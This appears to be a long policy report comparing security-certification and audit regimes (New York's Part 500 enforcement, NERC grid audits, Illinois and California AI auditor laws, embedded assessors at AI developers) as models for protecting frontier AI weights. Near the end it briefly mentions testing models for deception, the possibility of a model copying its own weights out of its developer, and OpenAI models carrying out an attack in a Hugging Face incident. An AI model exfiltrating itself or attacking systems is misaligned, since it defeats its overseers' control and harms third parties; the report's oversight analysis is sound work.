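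Healthplex, which manages dental insurance, paid $2 million in an August 2025 settlement that also required an outside audit of its multi-factor authentication. It had moved its email to a new system in 2021 without making sure that web browser logins required a second factor. An employee fell for a phishing message, and a hacker gained access to more than 100,000 emails going back 20 years. Healthplex discovered the breach in November 2021 but didn't report it until the following April. Pillsbury lists improper certifications for every year from 2018 to 2021. The new email system can't explain the first of these, because Healthplex hadn't installed it yet. The more likely reason is that Healthplex had no policy for deleting old data, which someone could have discovered by asking to see the policy.

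The department's 2022 case against Robinhood Crypto, a cryptocurrency trading firm, began with a "safety and soundness examination", a general check of how a company is run, rather than a breach, according to Mintz's *Cryptocurrency Compliance Matters* (2022). The department found that the firm relied on its parent company's cybersecurity programme without adapting it to its own business, and that it had certified compliance improperly. Digital Policy Alert's *Penalty issued as part of Robinhood Crypto Cybersecurity Settlement* records that the firm paid $30 million and had to hire an independent consultant. The penalty also covered violations of money-laundering and virtual currency rules, so it is a poor guide to what a false certification alone would cost.

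### Most cases start with a breach

| Settlement | Penalty | How the problems came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Residential Mortgage Services, 2021 | $1.5 million | Examiners found an unreported breach |
| Robinhood Crypto, 2022 | $30 million, partly for other violations | Examination |
| EyeMed, 2022 | $4.5 million | Breach |
| Healthplex, 2025 | $2 million | Breach |
| Eight car insurers, 2025 | Over $19 million in total | Breaches |
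| Order Express, 2026 | $250,000 | Ransomware attack |
| Mr. Cooper, 2026 | $4.75 million | Breach |
| Rocket Mortgage, 2026 | $2 million | Examiners found six unreported breaches |

Two of the first six settlements, Robinhood's and Residential Mortgage's, began with an examination, though Goodwin's review of the six, *NYDFS Escalates and Expands Cybersecurity Enforcement* (2022), describes Robinhood's as the only one. Bloomberg Government's *NY Fines Auto Insurance Companies $19 Million Over Data Breaches* (2025) traces the insurers' cases to attacks, and Law360's *Money Services Co. Fined $250K For Cyber Lapses* does the same for Order Express's.

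Those first six settlements and the later ones in the table, counting each car insurer separately, include 15 cases that began with a breach and three that began with an examination. In two of those three, the examiners found breaches that the company hadn't reported. Only Robinhood's case began with weak security that no hacker is known to have exploited. These proportions are rough because the department has settled other cases, including some with cryptocurrency firms it had examined.

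Goodwin found that all six of the early settlements included a charge of false certification. But the department doesn't seem to have discovered the problem through the certification in any of the 18 cases. It could only add the charge once a breach or an examination had exposed the problem. This weakens the incentive to be honest. A company that admits gaps gives the department a list to follow up, while one that hides them will probably get away with it unless hackers break in or examiners look in the right place. The department doesn't appear to publish how many companies file acknowledgments, which would help show whether the 2023 changes made executives more candid.

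Examinations can find break-ins that companies fail to report. Rocket Mortgage did not report six email break-ins that occurred between December 2019 and August 2021, and the department learned of them only through an onsite examination that October, according to *Rocket Mortgage agrees to pay New York $6.75M in cybersecurity penalties* (LaMantia, 2026). The penalty came five years later. In three of the break-ins, the hacker faced no second authentication step because of a software migration. In the other three, employees approved the hacker's login request. An executive could have truthfully certified that those last three accounts had multi-factor authentication, even though it did not keep the hacker out.

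Press accounts of the settlements with Rocket and its subsidiary Mr. Cooper don't mention a false certification. Insurance Journal's *New York Fines Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper $6.75M for Cybersecurity Violations* (2026) reports that Mr. Cooper had gone almost four years without a comprehensive risk assessment. A careful executive would notice such a gap before signing, because they could check whether the assessment document existed.

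### Does certification prevent breaches?

There appears to be no good evidence on whether requiring executives to certify security helps prevent breaches. The enforcement cases can't be used to settle this, because they mostly involve companies that hackers had already broken into. Thousands of companies file each year, and nobody knows how many breaches they avoided because an executive asked a difficult question before certifying.

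A researcher could compare breaches at New York companies with those at similar companies in other states, before and after 2018, but this would not easily separate the effect of certification from the effects of the breach-reporting duty and the long list of controls that Part 500 also introduced. Reported breaches might rise because companies had to disclose more of them, or fall because of the controls.

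The two-signature rule is newer still, and the department has barely begun to enforce it. Crowell & Moring's *NYDFS Ramps Up Health Care Cybersecurity Enforcement With $2.25 Million Settlement* notes that the department brought both the Healthplex case and a 2026 case against the insurer Delta Dental under the pre-amendment rules. The Rocket break-ins and the attack on Order Express also happened before the amendment.

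### Paperwork, blame and the board

Critics argue that certification mainly produces paperwork. A chief executive can't personally inspect thousands of computers, so the natural response is to have each manager sign a smaller certification and rely on those when signing the company's. Everyone can then use a document to shift the blame to someone else. Healthplex's record supports this view, since the company certified compliance year after year without a data deletion policy. The security chief has particular reason to worry, because the person most likely to know about a weakness has little power to approve the money to fix it.

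Supporters reply that certification forces senior people to pay attention. Under the 2023 amendment, the board must understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it and must confirm that management has provided sufficient resources. The security chief must report to the board in writing at least once a year, and the report must cover plans to fix material inadequacies. A chief executive would find it hard to claim ignorance of problems described in such a report.

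I would expect the second signature to matter more than the first, but that is a guess about how companies behave.

A chief executive who wants to certify compliance now needs the security chief's agreement. A security chief who has spent two years asking for money to replace an old system can therefore refuse to sign until the company pays for it. Refusing is practical because the company can still file on time using the acknowledgment form. The security chief loses this leverage if the chief executive can replace them with someone more willing to sign.

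### What would carry over to AI developers

New York's frontier AI office will be part of the same department, so the state's AI regulators will work alongside people who have read these filings for years. But AI developers generally don't need a financial licence, so Part 500 doesn't cover them. The RAISE Act has no comparable list of controls and doesn't appear to require a yearly signed certification, although the office might be able to require one through rulemaking.

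Part 500's definition of nonpublic information includes business information whose unauthorised disclosure would materially harm the company. A bank that trained its own valuable model would therefore probably have to protect the weights under the existing rules.

AI regulators could easily adopt New York's requirements that a company either certify compliance or acknowledge noncompliance, that two executives sign, and that the company keep the supporting evidence for five years. Together, these requirements would help a developer find a forgotten copy of its weights on a second cluster. Before signing that access to every copy requires two approvals, a careful executive would ask how the company had searched for copies, and the answer would go into the file. But New York's record suggests that certification would do little without routine examinations, which the RAISE Act doesn't appear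 to provide for. Most of the department's cases began with a breach, and a theft of weights may go unnoticed and never prompt a case.

Attacks by states are harder to certify against. No executive could honestly sign a statement that the company would stop a top-priority operation by a leading intelligence service, because no available test could support it. An executive could sign something like this:

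> Our logs for 2026 show two approvals for every copy made of our unpublished weights, except in the eleven cases listed. We searched all our sites and suppliers for unrecorded copies in October and found one, which we deleted. In June, an outside team of twelve spent ten weeks trying to copy the weights and failed. We have not shown that we could stop a leading state intelligence service, and we list the weaknesses we know such a service could use.

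The statement's first sentence covers only what was logged because the executives can't know about copies that weren't logged. This makes the sentence safer to sign but less informative, so the statement also needs the search. The outside test amounts to a little over two years of one person's work. The standard state operation that RAND's SL4 should stop is more than forty times as large.

The last sentence is an acknowledgment, and probably the most useful part for a regulator. Developers could truthfully make that acknowledgment today, and they wouldn't be admitting a violation unless the law required protection against nation-states. A developer could file the list only confidentially, because a spy could use it too.

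## When auditors check a fixed list: cybersecurity rules for electric utilities

New York's bank examiners can inspect a bank without suspecting a violation, but the bank's own executives still make the yearly statement about compliance. In the US electricity industry, outside auditors check companies on a schedule against a fixed list of security requirements. They have done this for more than fifteen years, long enough to show how much an auditor can learn from a sample of records and what happens to problems that aren't on the list.

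### Who writes the list and who checks it

In 2005, two years after a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress provided for mandatory reliability standards for the grid. People from the industry draft the standards and vote on them through the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then approves each standard or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to change a standard but can't write the new text itself.

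The cybersecurity rules are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, the first eight of which FERC approved in January 2008, according to its *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025). The standards generally apply to equipment that operates at 100 kilovolts or more, which leaves out the local lines that deliver power to homes. Each utility uses criteria in the standards to sort its computer systems into high, medium and low impact. A control centre that runs at least 1,500 megawatts of generation, more than a large nuclear reactor produces, must be rated at least medium. Most of the requirements apply to high- and medium-impact systems, and a much shorter list applies to low-impact ones.

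Six regional organisations carry out most of the audits for NERC. They audit the companies that run the grid minute by minute at least every three years, and others on a schedule that depends on risk. Reed Smith's *NERC’s enforcement power* (2019) explains that they can also make spot checks and that they expect utilities to report their own violations. FERC has led its own audits of a few utilities each year since fiscal year 2016. The maximum penalty is more than $1 million per violation per day.

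### One requirement through an audit

When a utility dismisses a control-centre engineer, it must act within 24 hours to end the engineer's remote access and unescorted entry to secure areas for its more important systems. It has 30 days to change any shared passwords the engineer knew.

An auditor usually gives about three months' notice. In its template letter, MRO, the regional organisation for much of the Midwest, asks the utility to send its "sampling populations" within four weeks. For this requirement, the population would be a list of everyone who left during the audit period. The auditor picks names from the list, and the utility must deliver the evidence by the day before the document review begins. For the engineer, the evidence might be a personnel record showing the time of the dismissal and a system log showing when the account stopped working, and the auditor would compare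 the two times.

A utility can use the notice period to tidy up, but this helps less than it might seem because the auditor checks what happened over several years. If a removal was three weeks late in 2024, the log will still show that in 2026 unless someone falsifies it. An inspection of current settings alone would miss the delay.

FERC's audit teams also interview employees and managers, watch staff demonstrate their procedures, and inspect equipment in the field. An interview might reveal that the personnel office tells the security team about departures only on Fridays, which would mean the late removal of access resulted from a routine process rather than a one-time mistake.

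For each requirement, the auditor records one of four results: no finding, potential noncompliance, an enforcement action already under way, or not applicable. Potential noncompliance then goes to separate enforcement staff, according to *More about Compliance Monitoring*, a page from ReliabilityFirst, another of the regional organisations. The auditor can also note an "area of concern" when something looks risky but doesn't break a rule.

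The auditor can only pick names that are on the list, so the check misses a contractor whose employer never told the utility that the contractor had left. A careful auditor would also take the accounts that are still active and check whether each owner still works there. Promptly removing the engineer's access also proves little about what the engineer did beforehand, such as copying files on Monday night.

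### What sixty clean records show

Suppose the auditor picks 60 departures at random and finds that the utility removed access on time in every one. If the utility had been late in 5 percent of all cases, the chance of finding no late removals in the sample would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6 percent, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the utility was late less than 5 percent of the time. The sample is much weaker evidence against rarer faults.

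| Share of removals that were late | Chance that 60 random cases all pass |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 4.6 percent |
| 2 percent | 30 percent |
| 1 percent | 55 percent |
| 0.1 percent (one in 1,000) | 94 percent |

To rule out a 1 percent fault rate with 95 percent confidence, the auditor would need to check about 300 cases and find no faults. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 cases, which is more departures than many utilities have in an audit period.

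This is good enough for finding out whether a utility generally follows its procedure, but an attacker can get in even when the fault rate is far below 5 percent. If the utility removes access on time in 999 of 1,000 cases, the one dismissed engineer whose login still works can use it, and so can a hacker who buys the engineer's password.

The calculation also assumes a random sample. An auditor who picks the riskiest cases, such as dismissed administrators, will probably find more faults but can't use the calculation to estimate the overall fault rate.

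Sampling made sense when somebody had to pull paper files from a cabinet. When departure records and access logs are both electronic, a short program can compare all of them, and the auditor can use the time saved to check whether the records are complete. An AI regulator should also ask for complete checks instead of samples. If one of a developer's 40 copies of its model weights is unprotected, checking 10 at random gives only a 25 percent chance of finding it, and checking all 40 is not much more work.

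### Does passing the audit make a utility harder to attack?

Critics of the CIP standards often cite a $10 million fine that NERC announced in January 2019, its largest up to then. The fine was for 127 violations by an unnamed utility, which industry sources identified as Duke Energy. NERC said the violations "collectively posed a serious risk", and most took place between 2015 and 2018, according to E&E News' *Grid regulator hits utility with record $10M fine*. None was known to have caused a blackout. Reed Smith's summary of the alleged failures includes an inaccurate inventory of systems, undocumented changes and missed annual training.

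This is weak evidence of checkbox compliance, because the company hadn't met the requirements on the list. It is better evidence that a large utility could neglect mandatory requirements for years. The fine averaged about $79,000 per violation, and Duke's 2018 revenue was over $24 billion.

A better test is whether the list leaves things out. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the standards with a voluntary cybersecurity framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2019) gives results for twelve categories of practice for identifying risks and protecting systems. The standards fully addressed one, access control. They substantially addressed two, partially addressed seven, and didn't address the other two, business environment and risk management strategy.

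A utility could therefore have passed every audit without a strategy for managing cyber risk. But GAO compared one document with another, so its results don't show that utilities lacked the practices missing from the rules. Many companies do more than the rules require, and a gap under "business environment" may not help a hacker much.

FERC's own audits come closer to showing what happens in practice. Its staff reached nearly the same conclusion in 2023, 2024 and 2025: most of what utilities had in place met the requirements, but potential violations and security risks remained. *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities, describes the same conclusion in this October's report. FERC doesn't publish how many requirements make up "most".

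In 2025, auditors found that some utilities had left small generators out of their totals when rating their control centres. In one case, more than 500 small generators had a combined capacity of over 1,700 megavolt-amperes, roughly the size of the medium-impact threshold. A utility that rates such a centre as low impact can follow the short list of rules for low-impact centres fully and still lack most of the protection the centre needs. In 2026, auditors found outside companies controlling generation for several operators from one place. Each operator rated itself low, although together they met the medium criteria. Another company ran new generation above the threshold for more than a year before it registered with NERC, and until then nobody had assessed which rules applied.

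In all these cases, the failure came before anyone checked a control. An auditor who works from an AI developer's registry would similarly miss a forgotten copy of the weights. But FERC's auditors found the misrated centres because they checked how utilities had drawn up the list as well as what was on it.

Attack figures don't show whether the standards work. GAO reported in 2019 that no cyber incident had caused a power outage in the United States. From 2014 to 2018, companies reported 17 suspected cyberattacks to the Department of Energy. Only four turned out to be related to cybersecurity, and none disrupted the grid. This could be because security was good or because attackers had no reason to cause a blackout.

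Spies may also prefer to wait inside a network. In 2023 the FBI warned a small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, that hackers were in its network. The security company Dragos later reported that a Chinese group had been inside for more than 300 days, without interrupting the power. The theft of an AI model would be similarly easy to overlook.

A researcher could test the standards' effect more directly by comparing intrusions at control centres just above the 1,500-megawatt threshold, which are subject to the longer list, with intrusions at those just below it. The two groups should otherwise be fairly similar. But the researcher would need intrusion and audit records that regulators keep confidential, and there may be too few known intrusions to compare.

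### The case for a mandatory floor

Defenders of the standards can accept most of these criticisms. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called mandatory CIP standards a "cornerstone" of keeping the grid secure, and minimum standards can be useful without stopping every attack. They should most help the companies that would otherwise do least. GAO heard that larger companies attract most of the skilled security staff, leaving smaller ones with less skilled people. Someone with little training can follow an instruction to remove access within 24 hours, but would have much more trouble designing a security programme.

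Utilities recover security costs through the prices they charge customers. An official at a national laboratory told GAO that, as a result, many choose the cheapest protections rather than the ones suited to their risks. A legal requirement makes security spending easier to justify.

The early history supports the defenders on one point. The first version of the standards let utilities decide which of their assets were critical. In April 2009 NERC's chief security officer, Michael Assante, told the industry that only 29 percent of the generation companies in a survey had identified even one critical asset. Some of the others were surely right that they had none, since losing one small plant wouldn't bring down the grid, but reporting none also exempted a company from most of the rules. NERC later replaced this discretion with fixed criteria such as the 1,500-megawatt threshold. AI developers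 now have a similar choice about which systems their security promises cover.

The argument is weaker for the smallest utilities. Most of their systems count as low impact, so the minimum requirements are weakest where they would help most. GAO warned in 2019 that attackers could strike many of these smaller sites at once. The December 2015 attack on Ukraine cut off power to about 225,000 customers by hitting three local distribution companies, and the CIP standards mostly exclude local distribution.

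### Why the public can't see who broke the rules

NERC used to publish notices that described violations and penalties but blacked out the utility's name. This didn't hide the name very well. A week after NERC posted one notice, *Duke agreed to pay record fine for lax security* (Sobczak and Behr, 2019) identified the utility as Duke, based on industry sources.

Meanwhile, Michael Mabee, a grid security campaigner, was requesting the names in older cases under freedom of information law. FERC (2019) gave notice that it intended to release information over NERC's objections. In August 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed publishing each violator's name, the standards violated and the penalty, while keeping the technical details secret. The Joint Trade Associations (2019), which represent utilities and large electricity users, acknowledged that the proposal was meant to provide "greater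 transparency".

Thirteen months later the staffs reversed themselves in a new paper that recommended ending even the redacted notices, arguing that identifying violators could expose vulnerable systems to further attacks. Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen told Utility Dive that this was "a complete 180". The public now must rely mostly on anonymous summaries, such as FERC's yearly lessons from its audits.

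The security argument is good while a flaw is still open, but much weaker once the utility has fixed it, especially for a notice that gives only a name, a standard and a fine. New York's financial regulator publishes far more than that about the companies it penalises.

Secrecy has made it harder to judge whether enforcement works. *Duke Redux*, by the campaigner Mabee, matched the 2019 case with a penalty notice from 2010, when Duke was fined $5,000 for violating what Mabee describes as the same rules. The later fine covered far more violations, so the two are hard to compare, but outsiders could not have asked why a company had broken the same rules again without knowing that both cases involved Duke. The Foundation for Resilient Societies (2019), another critic, told FERC to "step up its regulatory game" after fourteen years in which it could have built a tough enforcement regime. Without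 the notices, outsiders have little evidence to support or reject that charge.

Anonymous reports would also work less well for AI. More than a thousand companies are registered with NERC, so a lesson drawn from "some registered entities" reveals little about which companies were involved. There are only a handful of large frontier developers, so readers could often guess which one a report described. An AI regulator would probably have to choose between naming the company and leaving out the finding.

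### Would a fixed list go out of date too quickly for AI?

One objection to copying these standards is that electrical equipment can stay in service for decades, while AI developers rebuild their computing clusters every few years and constantly change the software on them. NERC's record of slowness partly supports this objection.

| Problem | When it arose | When FERC approved a standard |
|---|---|---|
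| Using virtual machines securely | NERC began a project in 2016 | March 2026 |
| A coordinated attack on many smaller sites | GAO raised it in 2019 | March 2026 |
| Spotting intruders already inside a network | The SolarWinds hack exposed the danger in December 2020 | June 2025, with an expanded version in August 2026 |

MRO (2026) lists the March approvals, and Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* covers the August approval, which phases in the duty to comply. A virtual machine is software that behaves like a separate computer, so one physical machine can do the work of several. Cloud companies had built their businesses on virtual machines well before 2016. AI developers rent much of their computing from those companies, so a ten-year wait for rules on virtual machines would be far too long for them.

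Much of this delay comes from how NERC makes rules, though. Industry drafts and votes on each standard, and FERC can only approve it or ask for changes. New York's financial regulator writes its own rules, and it finalized its 2023 cybersecurity amendment about a year after formally proposing it. The state's new AI office need not be as slow as NERC either.

The objection also applies to some requirements much more than others. A rule that names a type of firewall or assumes that each computer is a physical box will become outdated. A rule to remove a dismissed employee's access within 24 hours makes as much sense today as it did in 2008, and a rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights would also last, because neither depends on the hardware. A regulator could put durable requirements like these in the rules and technology-specific details in guidance that it can update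 more often.

Even then, an auditor can check the wrong thing. Utilities must keep a baseline record of the software on important systems and document changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a vendor can change how an AI tool behaves by updating the model behind it, without altering anything in that baseline. An auditor would then find nothing wrong in the records. The grid also changes more than the objection implies, since the hundreds of small generators that confused the control-centre ratings are a fairly recent development. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) sets out to evaluate whether the standards still provide enough baseline protection.

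The gap between audits is a bigger problem for AI than the age of the list. A research team could create a cluster, copy the weights to it and delete the cluster between two audits three years apart. More frequent audits would help only a little. A developer could instead run a program every day that searches its storage for unregistered copies of the weights. The auditor would then hide a dummy file, see whether the program finds it, and check what staff did about earlier alerts.

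NERC may soon have rules for some of the buildings where developers keep their models. In July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to write mandatory reliability standards for data centres and other large computing loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). But NERC's legal authority covers the reliability of the grid, so its auditors might check whether a data centre could destabilise the power supply but have no grounds to ask who can copy the model weights stored there.

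## Independent assessors: who appoints them, what they see and what they may publish

Grid auditors may have no grounds to ask who can copy a model's weights, but from 2028 Illinois will require an audit that can raise the question. A utility can't pick the body that audits it, whereas an AI developer in Illinois will choose and pay its own auditor. People call nearly every outside assessor of AI developers "independent", so it helps to ask something more specific:

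- **Who chooses the assessor?** A company that can pick from several firms may prefer the one that is easiest to satisfy.
- **Who pays?** An assessor who hopes for another contract next year has a reason to soften this year's report.
- **Who sets the scope?** The scope determines both what the assessor examines and how much access it gets.
- **Who controls publication?** If the developer can remove findings, the report may tell outsiders very little.

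An assessor's independence is at risk when the company that pays the assessor also chooses it. Industry funding alone doesn't always make an assessor dependent. Fees from national banks fund the federal agency that examines them, but a bank can't dismiss its examiner or reduce its fees because of a harsh report.

### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Large frontier developers must hire an auditor every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, if that is later. The duty to publish a framework starts on the same day, so the first auditors may have only a short record to examine.

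The developer chooses the auditor, and no state official has to approve the choice. The act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but it doesn't mention expertise in computer security. A firm that is good at testing whether a chatbot will help make a weapon could therefore qualify without employing anyone who has tested a network's defences by trying to break in.

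The developer also pays the auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the fee can't depend on the audit's results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but they don't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor after a year, or an auditor's staff from applying for jobs at the company they are auditing.

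The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. "Materials" clearly covers policies, contracts and access logs, but less clearly covers an administrator's account for testing whether a dummy file can be copied, or an hour with the engineer who runs the storage system. An auditor could argue for both, because the act requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, and auditors of computer controls usually interview staff and test some controls themselves. But a developer could also argue that the auditor is entitled only to paperwork.

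### The state reads the redacted version

The auditor's signed report must describe the audit's methods, the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, and any material deviations from the law and the reasons for them. The developer then has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the act allows the developer to redact what it shows them.

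The developer therefore controls most of what the state learns from the developer's audit. It can't remove a finding merely because it is embarrassing but, as in California, it can redact what is necessary to protect its cybersecurity. Nearly every serious finding about weight security could fall under that exception. If an auditor discovered a copy of the weights protected by only a single password, the developer would be right to hide that from the public until it had fixed the problem, but the case for hiding it from the Attorney General is much weaker.

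The developer must describe its redactions in general terms, but the auditor has no express right to object to them. Another part of the act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some of them. Officials might do so by subpoena, but that would be a slow way to learn about an unfixed flaw.

A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. A bad audit result carries no penalty by itself, but failing to comply with the framework does, and the report could be evidence of that failure. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege. For the public, guiding regulators is much of an audit's purpose, but it is also a reason a developer might want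 its auditor to look at as little as possible.

### Does "substantially complied" mean the security is strong?

The Illinois report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10 of the act. Like California's SB 53, that section sets no minimum level of protection, so the auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its own framework.

If a developer promises two approvals for every copy of its weights but fails to get them for one copy, an auditor would probably have to report a deviation. The auditor might report none at a developer that promised only "appropriate" controls, even if any administrator there could copy the weights alone.

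Cooley describes a broader role for AI audits, which is to verify the "actual effectiveness" of measures against risk. Part of the statute supports this reading. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and a thorough auditor could treat restrictions on copying weights as one of them. But the same sentence of the statute refers to the senior staff responsible for implementation, which suggests that the phrase means controls that make the company follow its rules. Levi and colleagues also read it this way.

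The ban on misleading statements gives an auditor a better chance to test how strong a developer's security is. It is part of Section 10, so an audit of compliance with that section has to cover it. If a developer tells customers that its weights would withstand an attack by a criminal syndicate, and that claim is material to how it manages catastrophic risk, the auditor has a reason to ask for the evidence. The auditor would also have a reason to ask if the developer's framework named the attackers it aimed to stop, because complying with the framework would then require being able to stop them. In both cases, the auditor can test how strong the security is only because the developer chose to make a claim about it.

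The audit doesn't cover the whole act, although both law firms say it does. It excludes the sections on incident reporting (Section 15) and whistleblower protection (Section 20). The auditor must consider whether the developer's framework deals with incidents, but doesn't have to check whether the developer reported them.

The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released for discussion in June 2026, goes further. Developers would hire a federally licensed verification organisation twice a year. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, that organisation would assess both whether the developer complied and whether the framework and the measures against risk were adequate. It would have access to staff, records and unredacted materials. A federal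 centre would receive the results and could refer problems to the US Attorney General.

If Congress passed something similar, developers might be able to follow it instead of the Illinois act. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if it required audits at least as rigorous as its own. The statute's wording is narrower than that summary suggests, because it refers to audits of risk assessments and incident reporting but doesn't mention weight security. A federal standard might therefore qualify even if its auditors never looked at how a company stores its weights.

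### California regulates auditors but doesn't require audits

California came close to requiring audits a year before Illinois. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an outside auditor annually and send the results to the Attorney General, but legislators removed the requirement. Industry groups that opposed another California bill, AB 1405, warned in a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the field of AI auditing was "virtually non-existent", with neither common procedures nor rules for auditors' conduct.

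Governor Newsom signed two laws on September 9, 2026 that begin to fill this gap (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register with the same agency from January 1, 2029.

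| | Illinois audit | Verification organisation under SB 813 | Registered auditor under AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law require a frontier developer to use one? | Yes, from 2028 | No | Only if another law requires the audit |
| Who chooses it? | Developer | Client | Client |
| Who may pay it? | Developer | The company it assesses | The company it audits |
| What sets the scope? | Section 10 of the act | Mainly the contract | The contract and the law behind the audit |
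| Who gets the findings? | Public and state, after redaction | No duty to publish them | The company it audits |

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that the law doesn't require anyone to hire a verification organisation, but companies may still want to. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a company's audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer whose stolen model helped a criminal could use a good audit in its defence, so developers have a reason to buy audits, especially favourable ones.

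Each organisation must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but it doesn't have to reveal what it found at any company. The agency must set procedures for suspending organisations, and these have to take account of conflicts of interest and "lapses in cybersecurity". Such lapses matter for the security of model weights because an assessor's laptop may hold a description of the developer's defences.

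The version of SB 813 before the committee in July would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance and an "advanced" one for systems that went well beyond it. The advanced standard covered security among other outcomes, so an assessor might have had to judge how strong a company's protections were. The final law has neither the commission nor the two-tier standard. It describes the organisations as experts in "the risks posed by an AI system or model", which may or may not include model theft.

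AB 1405 has the more detailed rules on conflicts of interest. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess their own work, and nobody may take part in an audit if they were materially responsible for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. Audit staff may not look for a job at the company while auditing it. An earlier version would have barred them from taking a job there for a year afterwards, but the final law lets them start the day after the audit ends.

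Illinois would improve its audit by adopting the AB 1405 rule that a registered auditor must list anything within the scope that nobody assessed, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. A reader might then learn that the auditor saw the main data centre's logs but none from the company's cloud supplier. Illinois requires a description of the information reviewed, from which a careful reader might work out what was missing, but it doesn't expressly require the auditor to list the gaps.

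Registration is weak evidence of an auditor's quality. Auditors submit their procedures and certifications, and the state publishes a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because it expected a separate Californian regime to add to fragmentation while international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws.

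On December 7, 2026, some California legislators introduced the Assure Act, which would put third-party auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). The bill would also let state officials halt a model's training in an emergency, according to *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Auditors who work inside a company all year would be more likely to notice a short-lived copy of the weights than auditors who visit once. The independence of these in-house auditors would depend on whether the company could choose and dismiss them.

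### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have given outside assessors access without a law requiring it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of the nonprofit METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work full time inside large banks. It can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

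METR's access to Anthropic is comparable to a bank examiner's, but its appointment is not. A bank examiner has legal authority and stays whether or not the bank approves of the last report. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and has no equivalent right to stay. Anthropic would damage its reputation by ending the arrangement after a critical report, and that risk may protect METR quite well while people are watching.

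OpenAI followed in November with four "embedded assessors" (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication. An assessor could presumably refuse a delay, but may not want to do so often if it hopes for continued access.

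Neither arrangement appears to be designed mainly to check weight security. METR measures what AI systems can do and how risky they are. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive people, Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and Transluce builds tools for examining their behaviour. None of the four is primarily a network security company, but they may still come across relevant evidence, such as evidence that a model could or could not copy its own weights out of the AI developer.

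METR's "employee-like" access at Anthropic might go further, but if Anthropic limits access to its weights as it says it does, an ordinary employee can't see every place where they are stored. An assessor with the same access couldn't either, and would need an administrator's view to check Anthropic's claim. Each assessor with that view would be another insider whom a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit.

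Anthropic has proposed that the law set stricter terms than either company has to meet now. The policy framework it published in June, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would require developers to work regularly with at least one evaluator that had no financial interest in them. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and publish a review that also covers whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise write more or less what they liked, including about the developer's conduct during the review.

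Having the auditor comment on a developer's redactions is a good idea that Illinois could easily adopt. An auditor who writes that a developer "removed one serious finding that it had already fixed" tells the Attorney General exactly what to ask for without giving a spy anything useful.

The proposal is less helpful on the theft of model weights. In the accompanying essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing in four areas, including cybersecurity. The cybersecurity test would cover the danger that a model's hacking ability poses to others, so a model could pass it even if its weights were stored on a badly protected server.

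### The $400,000 of credits

METR's investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shows that it can be hard to say whether a developer has paid its assessor. METR used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR used a model from the same family as those that had carried out the attack.

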